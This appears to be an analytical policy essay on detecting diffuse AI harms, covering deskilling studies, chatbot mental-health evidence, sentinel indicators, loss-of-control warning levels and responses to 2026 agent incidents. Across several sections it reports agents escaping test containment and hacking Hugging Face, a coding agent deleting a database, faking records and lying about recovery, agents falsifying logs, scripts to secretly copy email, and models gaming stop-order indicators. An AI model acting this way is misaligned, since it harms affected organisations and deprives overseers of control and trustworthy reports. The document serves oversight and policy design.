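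The schedule randomly separated AI days from other days only after the AI arrived, but the study compares days without AI before and after that point. That comparison isn't randomized, so anything else that changed over those months could explain the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, lists shifts in the mix of patients, seasonal variation and general trends. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found lower odds of detection. They didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for an examination, and those reasons could matter more than age or sex.

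The study's size is another reason for caution, because a drop has to be at least 4.7 points to be statistically significant. If the true loss were three points, most studies of this size would miss it, and any that found it would overstate it. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, also stayed almost the same, at about 0.06 per examination, but there were too few of them to support a firm conclusion.

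A Norwegian trial looked for the same effect and didn't find it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% afterwards. Among inexperienced doctors the share rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors.

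This trial can't rule out a moderate loss either. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 examinations per phase in each experience group, to detect a change from 30% to 35%. By the standard formula, that takes nearly 1,400 per phase, so the planned sample is large enough only if the two groups are combined. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. The Polish result is compatible with a loss of only about two points. A true loss of two to five points would fit both studies, as far as their different measures can be compared.

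Another problem is that the inexperienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden any harm from relying on AI. If practice alone would have raised their rate by five points and reliance on AI had lowered it by five, the trial would have shown no change. Neither study included clinics that went without AI over the same months, so neither could measure how much doctors' results would have changed anyway.

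If AI does erode skill, it can also distort the trials that measure its benefits. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before AI is introduced. Afterwards, they find them in 30% of patients when they use AI and 22% when they don't. A trial comparing examinations with and without AI would show a gain of eight points, but the detection rate with AI is only two points higher than before, and the rate without it is six points lower.

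### Chatbots and mental health

Much of the public concern about chatbots began with individual tragedies, including suicides after long conversations with one. A transcript that shows a chatbot giving someone terrible advice doesn't establish whether chatbots make suicide more common, since they may also persuade some people to seek help.

Few trials so far have tested whether using a chatbot does harm, which is what people most want to know. In 2025, Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI published a four-week experiment in which 981 people were randomly assigned to use ChatGPT by text or voice and to have different kinds of conversation with it. People who used it more each day reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence. But the researchers had not assigned the amount of use, so loneliness may have led to use rather than the reverse, as in the example of the 10 million adults.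 Every participant also had the chatbot, so the trial couldn't show whether having one at all did harm.

Another 2025 trial, by Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth, had a proper comparison group. It offered a chatbot called Therabot to about half of 210 adults with mental health problems and put the rest on a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms of depression had improved much more among those with the chatbot. But Therabot's designers had built it for therapy, and staff monitored its messages, so the result is weak evidence about general-purpose chatbots that people use unsupervised.

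OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that, in a given week, about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. These are large numbers, but they count distressed people who talk to ChatGPT, including those who would have been just as distressed without it. A rise could even be good news if it meant that more people were willing to talk about their thoughts.

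Health records can include people whom a trial would exclude. Psychiatrists in Denmark searched the notes of nearly 54,000 patients in one region and found 38, or about one in 1,400, whose chatbot use appeared to have had harmful consequences, such as reinforcing delusions. The true number could be much higher, because staff may not have asked about chatbots or recorded the answer. It might also be lower, because some patients may have been becoming delusional anyway and told the chatbot about their delusions. The study shows that such cases exist, but without a comparison group of similar patients who didn't use chatbots, it can't show how much harm the chatbots added.

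National suicide statistics are unlikely to show whether chatbots cause or prevent deaths. The United States has roughly 49,000 suicides a year, and the number changed by more than 1,000 in each year from 2020 to 2022, so a product that caused or prevented 1,000 deaths a year would probably go unnoticed. The evidence so far is therefore compatible with chatbots seriously harming some people while doing more good than harm overall.

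### Designs that still work

Researchers can measure the effects of a widely used product by comparing people who got it earlier with people who got it later. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another from 2004. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) compared students' survey answers at colleges that had Facebook with answers at colleges that didn't have it yet, and found that its arrival worsened mental health. The method works if the order of release is unrelated to existing trends in students' health, and if the gap between releases is long enough for the harm to appear.

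AI companies often release a new model almost everywhere within days, which leaves few places without it to compare. A regulator could ask them to release features that might affect mental health six months earlier in some regions than in others, and choose the order at random. Hospitals could stagger their adoption of AI in the same way. If two of the four Polish clinics had introduced AI six months after the other two, the later pair would have shown how much detection rates changed because of the season and the patients alone.

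Interruptions in access to AI can also serve as experiments. When Italy's data protection authority objected to ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, OpenAI blocked it in the country for about four weeks, and economists compared Italian programmers with those in countries that still had it. Many Italians got around the block with software that hid their location, which weakened the comparison. Bans and outages are also short. They can still help detect skill loss, because a profession that has lost its skills should do worse during an outage than it did before AI arrived. They are much less useful for studying depression, which may take months to develop or lift.

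If researchers can't assign people to use AI, they can assign an encouragement, such as a free subscription or a reminder to take a break, and compare everyone who received it with everyone who didn't. Suppose a free subscription raises the share of people who use a chatbot heavily from 40% to 60%, and heavy use raises the yearly risk of depression by one percentage point, from 8% to 9%. Since the offer changes the behaviour of a fifth of those who receive it, depression in the whole group rises by 0.2 points. A trial would need about 290,000 people in each group to detect that, compared with about 12,000 if the offer changed everyone's behaviour.

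Few universities could run a trial with 580,000 people, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could. For example, it could give its chatbot a memory of past conversations, randomly withhold the feature from one million users for a year, and compare them with one million who have it. If 0.15% of users would normally show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, the company could detect a 10% rise from a single week's data.

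A company comparing users with and without a feature would still have to check that a rise in expressed distress meant people were more distressed, not just more open about it. It could perhaps do this by surveying both groups or, with users' consent, linking their accounts to health records. Withholding the feature from some users also raises an ethical question if the feature makes the product safer. Withholding is easier to justify for features designed to keep people talking longer.

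Withholding a feature from a group of users shows how it affects people who already use the product. This answers a narrower question than whether AI is good for mental health, but it is usually the one a developer or regulator can act on. None of these designs would detect a gradual loss of human influence over a whole economy, because there is no unaffected economy to compare it with.

### How much proof to ask for

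Epidemiologists traced lung cancer to smoking without a randomized trial, but smokers were roughly ten times as likely as non-smokers to get it, and there were plenty of non-smokers to compare them with. A 10% increase in a common harm is much easier to mistake for the effect of something else. A government that demands the kind of proof it has for tobacco may never act on a harm of that size, even if it affects a great many people.

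Lawsuits would not help much either. In a civil case, a victim normally has to show that the product more likely than not caused the injury, and some US courts have taken this to mean that exposure must at least double the risk. Suppose a chatbot raises the yearly number of depression cases among its users from 50,000 to 55,000. It has caused 5,000 cases, but the probability that it caused any one patient's depression is only about 9%, so under this rule all 55,000 would lose if they sued.

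Regulators don't need to identify the 5,000. They can ask whether a measure would probably do more good than harm, and demand less evidence for measures that are cheap and easy to reverse.

| Decision | What should be enough |
|---|---|
| Require a company to hold back a group of users and publish the results | A plausible way in which the product could do harm |
| Have doctors regularly practise without AI, or warn users about heavy use | Observational studies that mostly point the same way, even if another explanation survives |
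| Withdraw a feature or ban a use | A randomized or natural experiment that shows harm, or several different methods that agree |
| Make a company compensate a particular person | Evidence that its product probably caused that person's harm |

By these standards, the colonoscopy studies already justify asking doctors to do some examinations without AI and tracking their performance. They don't justify taking the AI away, because the trial evidence that it helps doctors find adenomas is stronger than the evidence that it harms their skills. The employment studies justify helping young people look for work, which is worthwhile whatever is causing their difficulty, but not taxing companies that use AI.

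Officials should also be wary of the phrase "no significant effect", which can describe either a study that ruled out any loss larger than one point or a study too small to detect a loss of five. They should ask researchers for the largest harm consistent with the results, and compare that harm with the cost of preventing it.

If regulators act only on studies that show harm, a developer can avoid new rules by never withholding its system from a comparison group of users, just as it can avoid reporting risks by testing less. Regulators could remove that advantage by treating the lack of a feasible test as a reason for caution.

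## Can population indicators reveal what no single incident shows?

Tracing a diffuse harm to AI takes a comparison group and often years of data, but noticing that something has changed is easier. Public-health officials do this with sentinel indicators, measures they watch because a change signals harm that individual reports would not reveal. One more patient with a cough means little to a doctor, but officials who count such patients across a thousand clinics can see an epidemic starting.

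### From single cases to whole populations

In *Measuring the Quality of Medical Care* (1976), David Rutstein, a Harvard physician, and colleagues listed illnesses and deaths that good care should prevent. For some of them, such as diphtheria, they thought a single case justified asking "Why did it happen?" They called such cases sentinel health events. One case of diphtheria doesn't prove that a particular doctor failed, but vaccination prevents the disease, so somebody probably missed a chance to stop it. For conditions that sometimes occur despite good care, they proposed watching for sharp increases in the rate.

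In 1983 Rutstein and another group applied the idea to diseases caused by work. Mesothelioma is a cancer usually caused by asbestos, so a case suggests that the patient was exposed, even if no employer recorded it. But the cancer typically appears decades later, so the warning comes too late for most people who worked alongside the patient.

Health agencies also recruit a limited number of clinics, called sentinel sites, to report regularly, instead of relying on occasional reports from every doctor. In the United States, these clinics report the weekly share of visits that involve a fever with a cough or sore throat. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the figure about a week later and treats flu as unusually active when the share passes a baseline, the average for weeks outside the flu season plus two standard deviations (a measure of how much a number normally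 varies). In recent seasons the baseline has been about 3% of visits.

Wastewater testing covers people who never see a doctor, because infected people can shed a virus whether or not they feel ill. Peccia and colleagues measured the coronavirus in sewage sludge from New Haven, Connecticut, in spring 2020. Its level rose and fell 6 to 8 days before the published test results did, but only 0 to 2 days before the results when counted by the date of each test. Most of the early warning therefore came from avoiding delays in test reporting. Sewage can also reveal an outbreak that has made nobody visibly ill. In late May 2013, Israeli scientists found wild poliovirus in sewage from the south of the country, where it had paralysed no one.

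The FDA's Sentinel system looks for harm from medicines without waiting for a doctor to suspect it. In 2007 Congress ordered the agency to build such a system, and the full version started in 2016. The FDA sends insurers and health systems a query, such as how often people taking a certain drug go to hospital with bleeding. They run it on the patient records they hold and return totals. An answer can take weeks or months, partly because insurers need time to process claims.

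### Five tests of an indicator

A good indicator passes five tests:

- **It moves early.** Deaths from an epidemic rise weeks after infections do, when it is too late to prevent many of them.
- **People know its normal range.** Without its baseline, the CDC could not tell whether 3% of visits was high or low.
- **Few other things move it.** Mesothelioma usually points to asbestos, whereas a cough has dozens of possible causes.
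- **The organisation being watched can't easily manipulate it.** A town can't hide a virus in its sewage, but a hospital can classify a death differently.
- **People have agreed on a response beforehand.** Israel began giving children an extra oral polio vaccine in August 2013, more than two months after the discovery.

An AI indicator could fail several of these tests and still be worth publishing, but it would be a poor trigger for a rule.

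### Warning levels for loss of control

The most developed proposal for AI comes from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. During the Cold War, intelligence analysts listed the moves an enemy would probably make before attacking, such as massing troops, and then watched for them. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, apply this method to a system that its operators can no longer restrain or correct. They list seven behaviours to watch for:

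- scheming, which means secretly pursuing unwanted aims while appearing to comply
- manipulating people or other AI systems
- deception
- resisting shutdown or correction
- obtaining resources without permission
- pursuing a goal that matched the developer's intentions only during training
- drifting gradually away from safe behaviour

Their scale has six levels. "Real use" in the table means what they call production, where people use a system outside research and testing.

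| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0, Baseline | None of the behaviours, in research, testing or real use |
| 1, Low | The behaviours only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, Medium | Isolated cases in real use, or several research findings that point to the same behaviour |
| 3, High | Several cases in real use with a consistent pattern, two or more behaviours in the same system or context, or behaviours that are becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
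| 4, Severe | Widespread cases in real use, three or more behaviours in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, or systems that can operate outside their limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, Emergency | Controls that no longer work, failed corrections and large-scale harm, or a system that successfully pursues unwanted aims by itself, with effects that spread through infrastructure |

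In August, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rated the summer's incidents at Level 2. But it found two of the behaviours in the Hugging Face break-in and three in the UK AI Security Institute's case of the invented identities. Two behaviours in one system is a condition for Level 3, and three in one case is among the conditions for Level 4.

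In the autumn it became harder to defend the low rating on the grounds that all these agents were taking part in tests. According to Eurasia Review's opinion article *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, Anthropic reported on 9 October that Claude models had taken unintended actions, several of them during regular use. One had submitted a sensitive form on a real website. The company said the cases had minimal impact, but together with the summer's incidents they look more like a pattern than isolated cases.

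The wording of Level 4 also leaves unclear whether one of its first four conditions is enough or all four must hold. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted a company's live database in 2025, created more than 4,000 fake user records that masked the loss, and wrongly told its user that recovery was impossible. They find three of the behaviours in this case, which also involved concealment and measurable harm. If one condition is enough, the world had reached Level 4 before the scale came out, but if all four must hold, it had not, because such cases weren't widespread. The paper does not assign a current level.

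In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma separates Levels 3 and 4 more clearly, by whether people can still reverse the situation. They can at Level 3, but that ability starts to break down at Level 4. This seems a better criterion than counting behaviours. The UK institute stopped its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers, so its case was not at Level 4 by this standard.

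The levels have no normal range, because nobody has defined "sporadic" or "widespread" as a rate. Growing use could raise the rating even if agents were no more likely to misbehave than before. The table also has no time limit, so a case from 2025 could keep the rating up indefinitely. IST leaves the question of what anyone should do at each level to later publications. For now, the scale is most useful as a shared vocabulary, so that a legislator can ask a company which row its latest incident belongs in.

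### Numbers that only companies have

OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning could serve as an early indicator, since such conversations may come before a hospital admission or a death. But the company warned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the estimate considerably. Suppose a third of the flagged users, or 0.05% of all users, were flagged by mistake. If a new version of the detection software wrongly flagged 0.1% of all users, the estimate would rise to 0.2%, an increase of 400,000 people among 800 million users, without any increase in distress.

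OpenAI could separate the two effects by running the old software alongside the new for a few months. Preventing the company from influencing the estimate would be harder. A chatbot that changed the subject whenever a user mentioned suicide would probably lower the estimate and might make some users worse off.

Anthropic publishes an index of AI's role in the company's research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The index could change long before any harm occurs, and it is relevant to the fear that AI will soon speed up its own development. But the index has only a few months of history, all showing rapid growth, so it has no normal range.

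Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. A newer model might judge the same work differently, which could explain part of the rise. The company could test this by having the August model rate February's work again. Anthropic would still be producing the rating, though, and it might want a high figure to impress investors or a low one to reassure regulators. The index would work as a trigger only if someone decided in advance what should happen when it reached, say, 50%.

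Usage statistics could help reveal gradual changes that no single incident shows. Anthropic's Economic Index, which sorts Claude conversations by how people use the model, found that the share in which users handed over a whole task with little discussion rose from 27% to 39% over about eight months to August 2025. In its next report, a broader measure of automated use had fallen back slightly. New product features and different customers can change these numbers as easily as growing dependence on AI can.

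Statistics about what people do with AI's suggestions would reveal more. In the supermarket example, buyers at first rejected one suggested order in 200. If that rate fell to one in 1,000, either the software would have improved or the buyers would have stopped reading the orders. The chain could find out which by planting mistakes in the suggested orders and checking whether the buyers catch them, as in an approval queue.

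### Counting complaints about agents

The public can follow one indicator without any company's help. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. Eastern Eye reports that the observatory counts cases with clear evidence of scheming or related behaviour, such as agents that lie to users or get around a requirement for human approval. A Chinese news report, 新浪网's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), puts the count at 158 in June, 306 in July and 1,664 for the year so far.

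If about 158 cases a month were normal, chance alone would typically move the count up or down by about 13, so the July figure reflects a real increase in cases found. That doesn't mean agents misbehaved twice as often, because the observatory depends on people posting their conversations with AI on the social network X. Wider use of AI could explain the rise, as could news of the Hugging Face break-in, public from 16 July, which may have prompted people to post cases they would earlier have ignored.

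Weekly figures would help separate these explanations. If the rise began in early July, publicity about the break-in can't have started it. Researchers could also count all the agent conversations people posted, including uneventful ones. If that total had doubled too, the share involving misbehaviour would be unchanged.

Posts on X also can't reveal what happens inside a company. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes an OpenAI agent that wrote scripts intended to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI disclosed the case in November, a few weeks after it happened. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that in September OpenAI disclosed six more cases and announced a new system for disclosing them, so the count of disclosed cases may now rise simply because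 the company is more open.

Incident databases handle this kind of evidence badly. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), a machine-written entry in its incident monitor, records the whole July increase as a single entry. Someone counting entries would give 306 cases the same weight as one malfunctioning chatbot.

### Building an indicator: how often do agents stop too late?

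The opinion article in Eurasia Review proposes that the people responsible for a military AI system must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain unauthorized actions in the time available. This standard would also suit ordinary companies. In the article's example, an operator suspends a logistics system and receives a confirmation, but another agent that the system had put to work keeps changing deliveries through a separate service. Applying the standard doesn't require showing that the software intended to disobey. According to Hindustan Times, a UN scientific panel's description of loss of control also includes being unable to stop an AI system reliably.

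A population indicator could be the share of stop orders that take effect too late. Suppose a cloud company runs agents for thousands of customers, who together issue 50,000 stop orders a week. A stop is late if the agent, or any program it started, acts on an outside system more than ten seconds after the order. The company counts these actions from its own network records, because agents have sometimes falsified theirs.

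To set a baseline, the company records late stops for a year and finds an average of 100 a week, or 0.2%, with a standard deviation of 15. The year should include holidays and ordinary outages, since these are part of the normal range.

An alarm sounds if the weekly number passes 145, which is three standard deviations above the average of 100, or if it passes 130 in two consecutive weeks. If the weekly numbers vary randomly and follow a normal distribution, this rule gives about one false alarm in ten years. If the true number rises by half, to 150 a week, an alarm has about a 94% chance of sounding within two weeks. A rise of only 10% would take about a year, on average, to trigger one.

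The company needs to keep its original baseline, because updating it can hide a slow rise. Suppose late stops grow by 1% a week and the company compares each week with the previous 12. The number would stay only about 7% above the baseline, so an alarm would be unlikely even after late stops had doubled. Against the original baseline, the expected number would pass 145 after about 37 weeks.

**Response.** The company and its regulator agree on four steps before they start counting:

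1. Within a day, engineers check whether a change in the clocks, the records or the definition explains the rise.
2. If it doesn't, then within three days agents lose permission to start background programs unless a person approves each one.
3. Within two weeks, the company sends the regulator the weekly figures for each model version and type of task.
4. Once the number has been normal for four weeks, the company restores the permission to a small, randomly chosen group of customers, and to everyone if that group's number stays normal.

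The last step is gradual because the restriction itself may have brought the number down.

This indicator passes most of the tests. It can move before anyone suffers serious harm, it has a baseline, and the response is ready. It is weakest at ruling out other causes, since a slow network or longer assignments would also produce late stops. It also requires a lot of data. A small company that ran 1,000 practice stops a week would expect two late ones and couldn't detect a rise in the rate to three, so small companies would have to pool their figures.

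### Why a change doesn't reveal its cause

Suppose late stops jump to 160 a week just after the company introduces a new model. The model may be worse at obeying stop orders, or customers may be giving it longer jobs because it is more capable. Breaking the figures down by model version would show which version had more late stops, but the customers who switched first may differ from the rest. To find out whether the new model is worse at obeying stop orders, the company would have to assign similar jobs at random to the old and new versions.

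After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in the United States in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. In 2012 it used an early version of its Sentinel system to compare new users of dabigatran with new users of warfarin, an older drug, and found no sign that dabigatran caused more bleeding. The FDA probably received so many reports mostly because doctors were alert to problems with a new drug.

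The 2012 comparison did not adjust for all the differences between the two groups of patients. A later FDA study of more than 134,000 Medicare patients adjusted more carefully and found 28% more serious bleeding in the stomach and intestines with dabigatran, but fewer strokes, less bleeding in the brain and fewer deaths. The reports were accurate about bleeding in the stomach and intestines but gave a misleading picture of the drug overall.

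Requiring approval for background programs limits the damage whatever the cause, as the permission check does in the deleted-jobs example. Withdrawing the model is much more disruptive, so it should wait for the randomized comparison unless the late stops are causing serious harm.

### Objections to relying on indicators

**Indicators cover only the harms that somebody imagined.** Tkeshelashvili and colleagues concede that future AI may escape control in ways nobody has foreseen. A broad measure helps somewhat. In 2020, counts of deaths from all causes included people who had died of Covid-19 without being tested. Likewise, a count of late stops would rise if agents became harder to stop for any reason, including one no researcher had thought of. But the broader a measure is, the harder it is to detect a small harm in it.

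Keeping old evidence also helps. When Israeli scientists retested stored sewage, they found that poliovirus had been circulating since about February 2013, some three months before they first detected it. AI companies could likewise keep records and search them whenever someone identifies a new danger, as Anthropic did with its old test runs.

People may manipulate an indicator once it becomes a target. In the early 2000s, the English health service told ambulance crews to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that some services recorded a suspicious number of arrivals just under eight minutes, and that some had "corrected" their times. Similarly, if regulators punished companies when their AI systems were slow to obey stop orders, a company could change what counts as a stop order or make the stop button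 harder to find.

Developers can also train a model to do well on the indicator. A model might learn to stop promptly when a customer presses the official button but leave unfinished work with an agent on another service. Regulators could reduce this risk by varying the tests without notice, taking the figures from someone other than the developer, and publishing every delay instead of only the share above ten seconds. They could also penalize companies for hiding or falsifying the figures, but not for a week of poor results. None of these measures would stop a determined company, but each would make cheating harder.

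**Most of the data are private.** *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, December 2026) argues that people's ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. Outsiders have even less to work with than the companies. The FDA's system offers a partial solution. A regulator could send each company the same query and receive only totals, so no user's conversations would have to leave the company.

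However, the insurers that answer the FDA's queries don't make the drugs, whereas an AI developer would be reporting on itself. A regulator could send some queries to other companies instead, such as the cloud providers that run customers' agents or the websites that agents visit. Their records would show when an agent kept acting after its owner had told it to stop. But several of the largest cloud providers also develop AI models.

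## What did unmistakable incidents change?

The second half of 2026 comes close to testing the belief that a clear incident leads to action. Hugging Face was a named victim with good records, and five days after the first disclosure, OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible. Companies changed their practices within weeks, and California's governor signed two laws within two months. But by early December, no new US rule required developers to isolate their tests better.

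### July to December

Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission. In August, OpenAI restricted internal work on Astra and paused a major training run. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" on 26 August. It said it was isolating its test environments better, restricting internet access and monitoring more.

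The July letter asking the US government to help control the pace of automated AI research had about 1,337 signatories, including chief scientists and co-founders, according to Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter.

Congress was slower to respond. On 30 July, Branch (2026), of the consumer group Public Citizen, wrote in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that the incident had not yet led to significant oversight by Congress. According to Zvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, a reporter asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether Hugging Face had come up during his visit to the Capitol that summer, and he replied, "Not really."

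Most of the political movement came in September. On the 4th, the three state legislators who proposed an agreed pace for AI development called the break-in a "warning shot to us all", and KTVU reported that they expected AI to outpace government action. AI Central, a newsletter critical of the companies, reported that Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned the following week with a public warning. It also reported that, in the same week, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules and dropped its opposition to four California bills, Governor Newsom signed two of those bills, on AI auditors, and Senate negotiators were drafting a bill to give the leading developers a duty of care.

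On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive published his call to slow AI development. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* gives his reasons as AI's growing ability to build better AI and the Hugging Face break-in. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him, but President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A Chinese state newspaper called the proposal an attempt to hold China back.

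Newsom then ordered state agencies to recommend new safety rules by 16 November. At the end of September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. It relies largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the break-in. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he also accused the company of stonewalling the state's investigations. Two days later, Newsom released the recommendations, which include cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to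 *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026).

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. According to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*, he also asked Congress to let the government halt development of models too powerful to contain, and to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one.

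Congress had not agreed on any measures by 4 December. AP reports that Democrats, who take control next year, want safety standards, continuous outside evaluation and mandatory incident reporting, but that there is no consensus on which ideas could become law.

### How much did the incidents cause?

Some of this might have happened anyway. In June, Amodei was already complaining in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. The Business Times gives much of the credit for the improved chances of a federal law to the Democrats' midterm victories and growing public concern about AI's security risks and economic effects.

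The costliest step any company took in the autumn, Anthropic's six-week training delay, may not have been a response to an incident. Amodei said that no incident or specific concern had prompted it, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If so, a company can act without a danger signal, but the decision followed months of public alarm, so it isn't a clear example. Outsiders also can't verify the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knew the original start date, and that its current products came out on schedule. The post still argues that the company postponed something, because it also disclosed a delay in its stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

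The evidence that the incidents mattered is stronger in California. CalMatters links Newsom's order to public alarm over the break-ins, and the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024. OpenAI similarly reversed its position in August, when it asked for a stronger state law.

### Which causes did the responses address?

| Cause | Main responses | Fit with what investigators found |
|---|---|---|
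| Weak containment of tests | Anthropic's halt to evaluations, OpenAI's tighter isolation, California's lawsuit | Close, since better isolation would have protected Hugging Face |
| Model behaviour | Anthropic's delay to improve alignment, outside evaluators who can examine training | Close in aim, but nobody has shown that the remedies work |
| Speed of development | The employees' letter, the pacing proposals, a possible cap on AI research | Indirect |
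| Misuse | Anthropic's September report on misuse, delayed releases while it improves its filters | Poor, since no outsider directed the July attack |

Other responses, such as audits, incident reporting and the White House accord, make it more likely that someone notices a problem, whatever its cause.

Slowing development got the most attention in September, but the investigators did not find that haste caused the break-in. Amodei argues that a slower pace would free resources for safer operations, alignment and testing. That is plausible, though a company could use the extra time for something else. The link between haste and the break-in would be stronger if California proved its claim that OpenAI's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

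Some findings drew almost no public response. The agents had mostly discussed tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and removing such tasks from the test would have had little downside. An OpenAI team had also raised concerns in late May without getting an adequate response. California's experts propose extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, which might help people take similar warnings outside the company but would not make managers listen to them.

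AI Central makes a broader version of this criticism. It quotes Dan Guido, of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called the break-in "a containment failure with the safeties turned off." The newsletter argues that a duty of care, audits and embedded evaluators do nothing about how companies isolate tests, fix flaws in their infrastructure or decide when to switch safeguards off. It also says that the companies responsible largely wrote the remedies, and that large developers can afford them more easily than small ones. Branch agrees that OpenAI's own choices led to the break-in, but he wants mandatory evaluations and reporting, which are among the remedies AI Central considers irrelevant.

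The criticism was fair for the federal proposals of mid-September, but less fair for what followed. California's lawsuit asks a court to order secure test environments and monitoring, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the four experts who advised Newsom were academics and former officials or technology executives, and they wanted the state to set the standards. An outside evaluator could also inspect how a company isolates its tests, if the standard required it.

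The court order would matter more than the fine. The state wants $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. If a court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, though the court could count violations differently.

According to the lawsuit, an agent escaped again on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours until people stepped in. If that is right, OpenAI had become much better at detecting such behaviour than at stopping it. The allegations have not yet been tested in court, and OpenAI told CBS News that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has identified.

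### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, one of the two reactors at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people left the area. President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, which reported seven months later. It looked beyond the operators' mistakes and criticized their training, the control room and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

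The response fitted the cause fairly well. The Option Space, a newsletter that compares historical warnings, describes NRC reforms to operator training, emergency planning and the way equipment is designed for its users. The operators had lacked instruments showing whether the reactor core had enough cooling water, and the NRC also required these. In December 1979, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and compares their performance so that companies press one another to improve.

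In September 1977, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut the cooling water too soon. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned colleagues that this could happen again, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Because Davis-Besse escaped serious damage, the incident there led only to memos, and reforms came after the accident at Three Mile Island.

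Other consequences of the Three Mile Island accident matched its cause less closely. Utilities cancelled many planned reactors in the early 1980s, and the United States approved no new ones until 2012. The accident probably gets too much blame for this, because costs were already rising and electricity demand was growing more slowly.

The industry's institute shows that rules written by companies can be good. But its members agreed to inspections by an outside body backed by a regulator, whereas under the White House accord each company arranges its own auditors. Kemeny's commission also had months to establish the causes before the main reforms, while the outside investigators in 2026 had six days at OpenAI and could not examine how it had trained the model.

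### When warnings lead to action

The political scientist John Kingdon argued that major policy change briefly becomes possible when people can't deny a problem, a workable solution is ready and the politics are favourable. In California, the solution had existed since the 2024 bill, and the incidents made the problem undeniable. In Washington, the politics weren't favourable.

The Option Space identifies five conditions under which warnings lead to international agreements. After the Chernobyl nuclear disaster in April 1986, governments agreed on two binding treaties within five months. According to the newsletter, this would have been much less likely without the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

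| Condition | Chernobyl | AI incidents of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An institution ready to act | The IAEA, which could draft treaties | The EU's AI Office and California's agencies, but no equivalent of the IAEA |
| Clear attribution | Yes | Yes for who acted, but only partly for why |
| Harm across borders | Fallout over much of Europe | Attempts in more than one country, with little damage |
| Political alignment | Strong pressure on a Soviet Union that was becoming more open | Trump and Chinese state media both rejected a slowdown |
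| A solution at hand | A duty to warn other countries, and to help | Audits and reporting, but no proven way to stop models from cheating |

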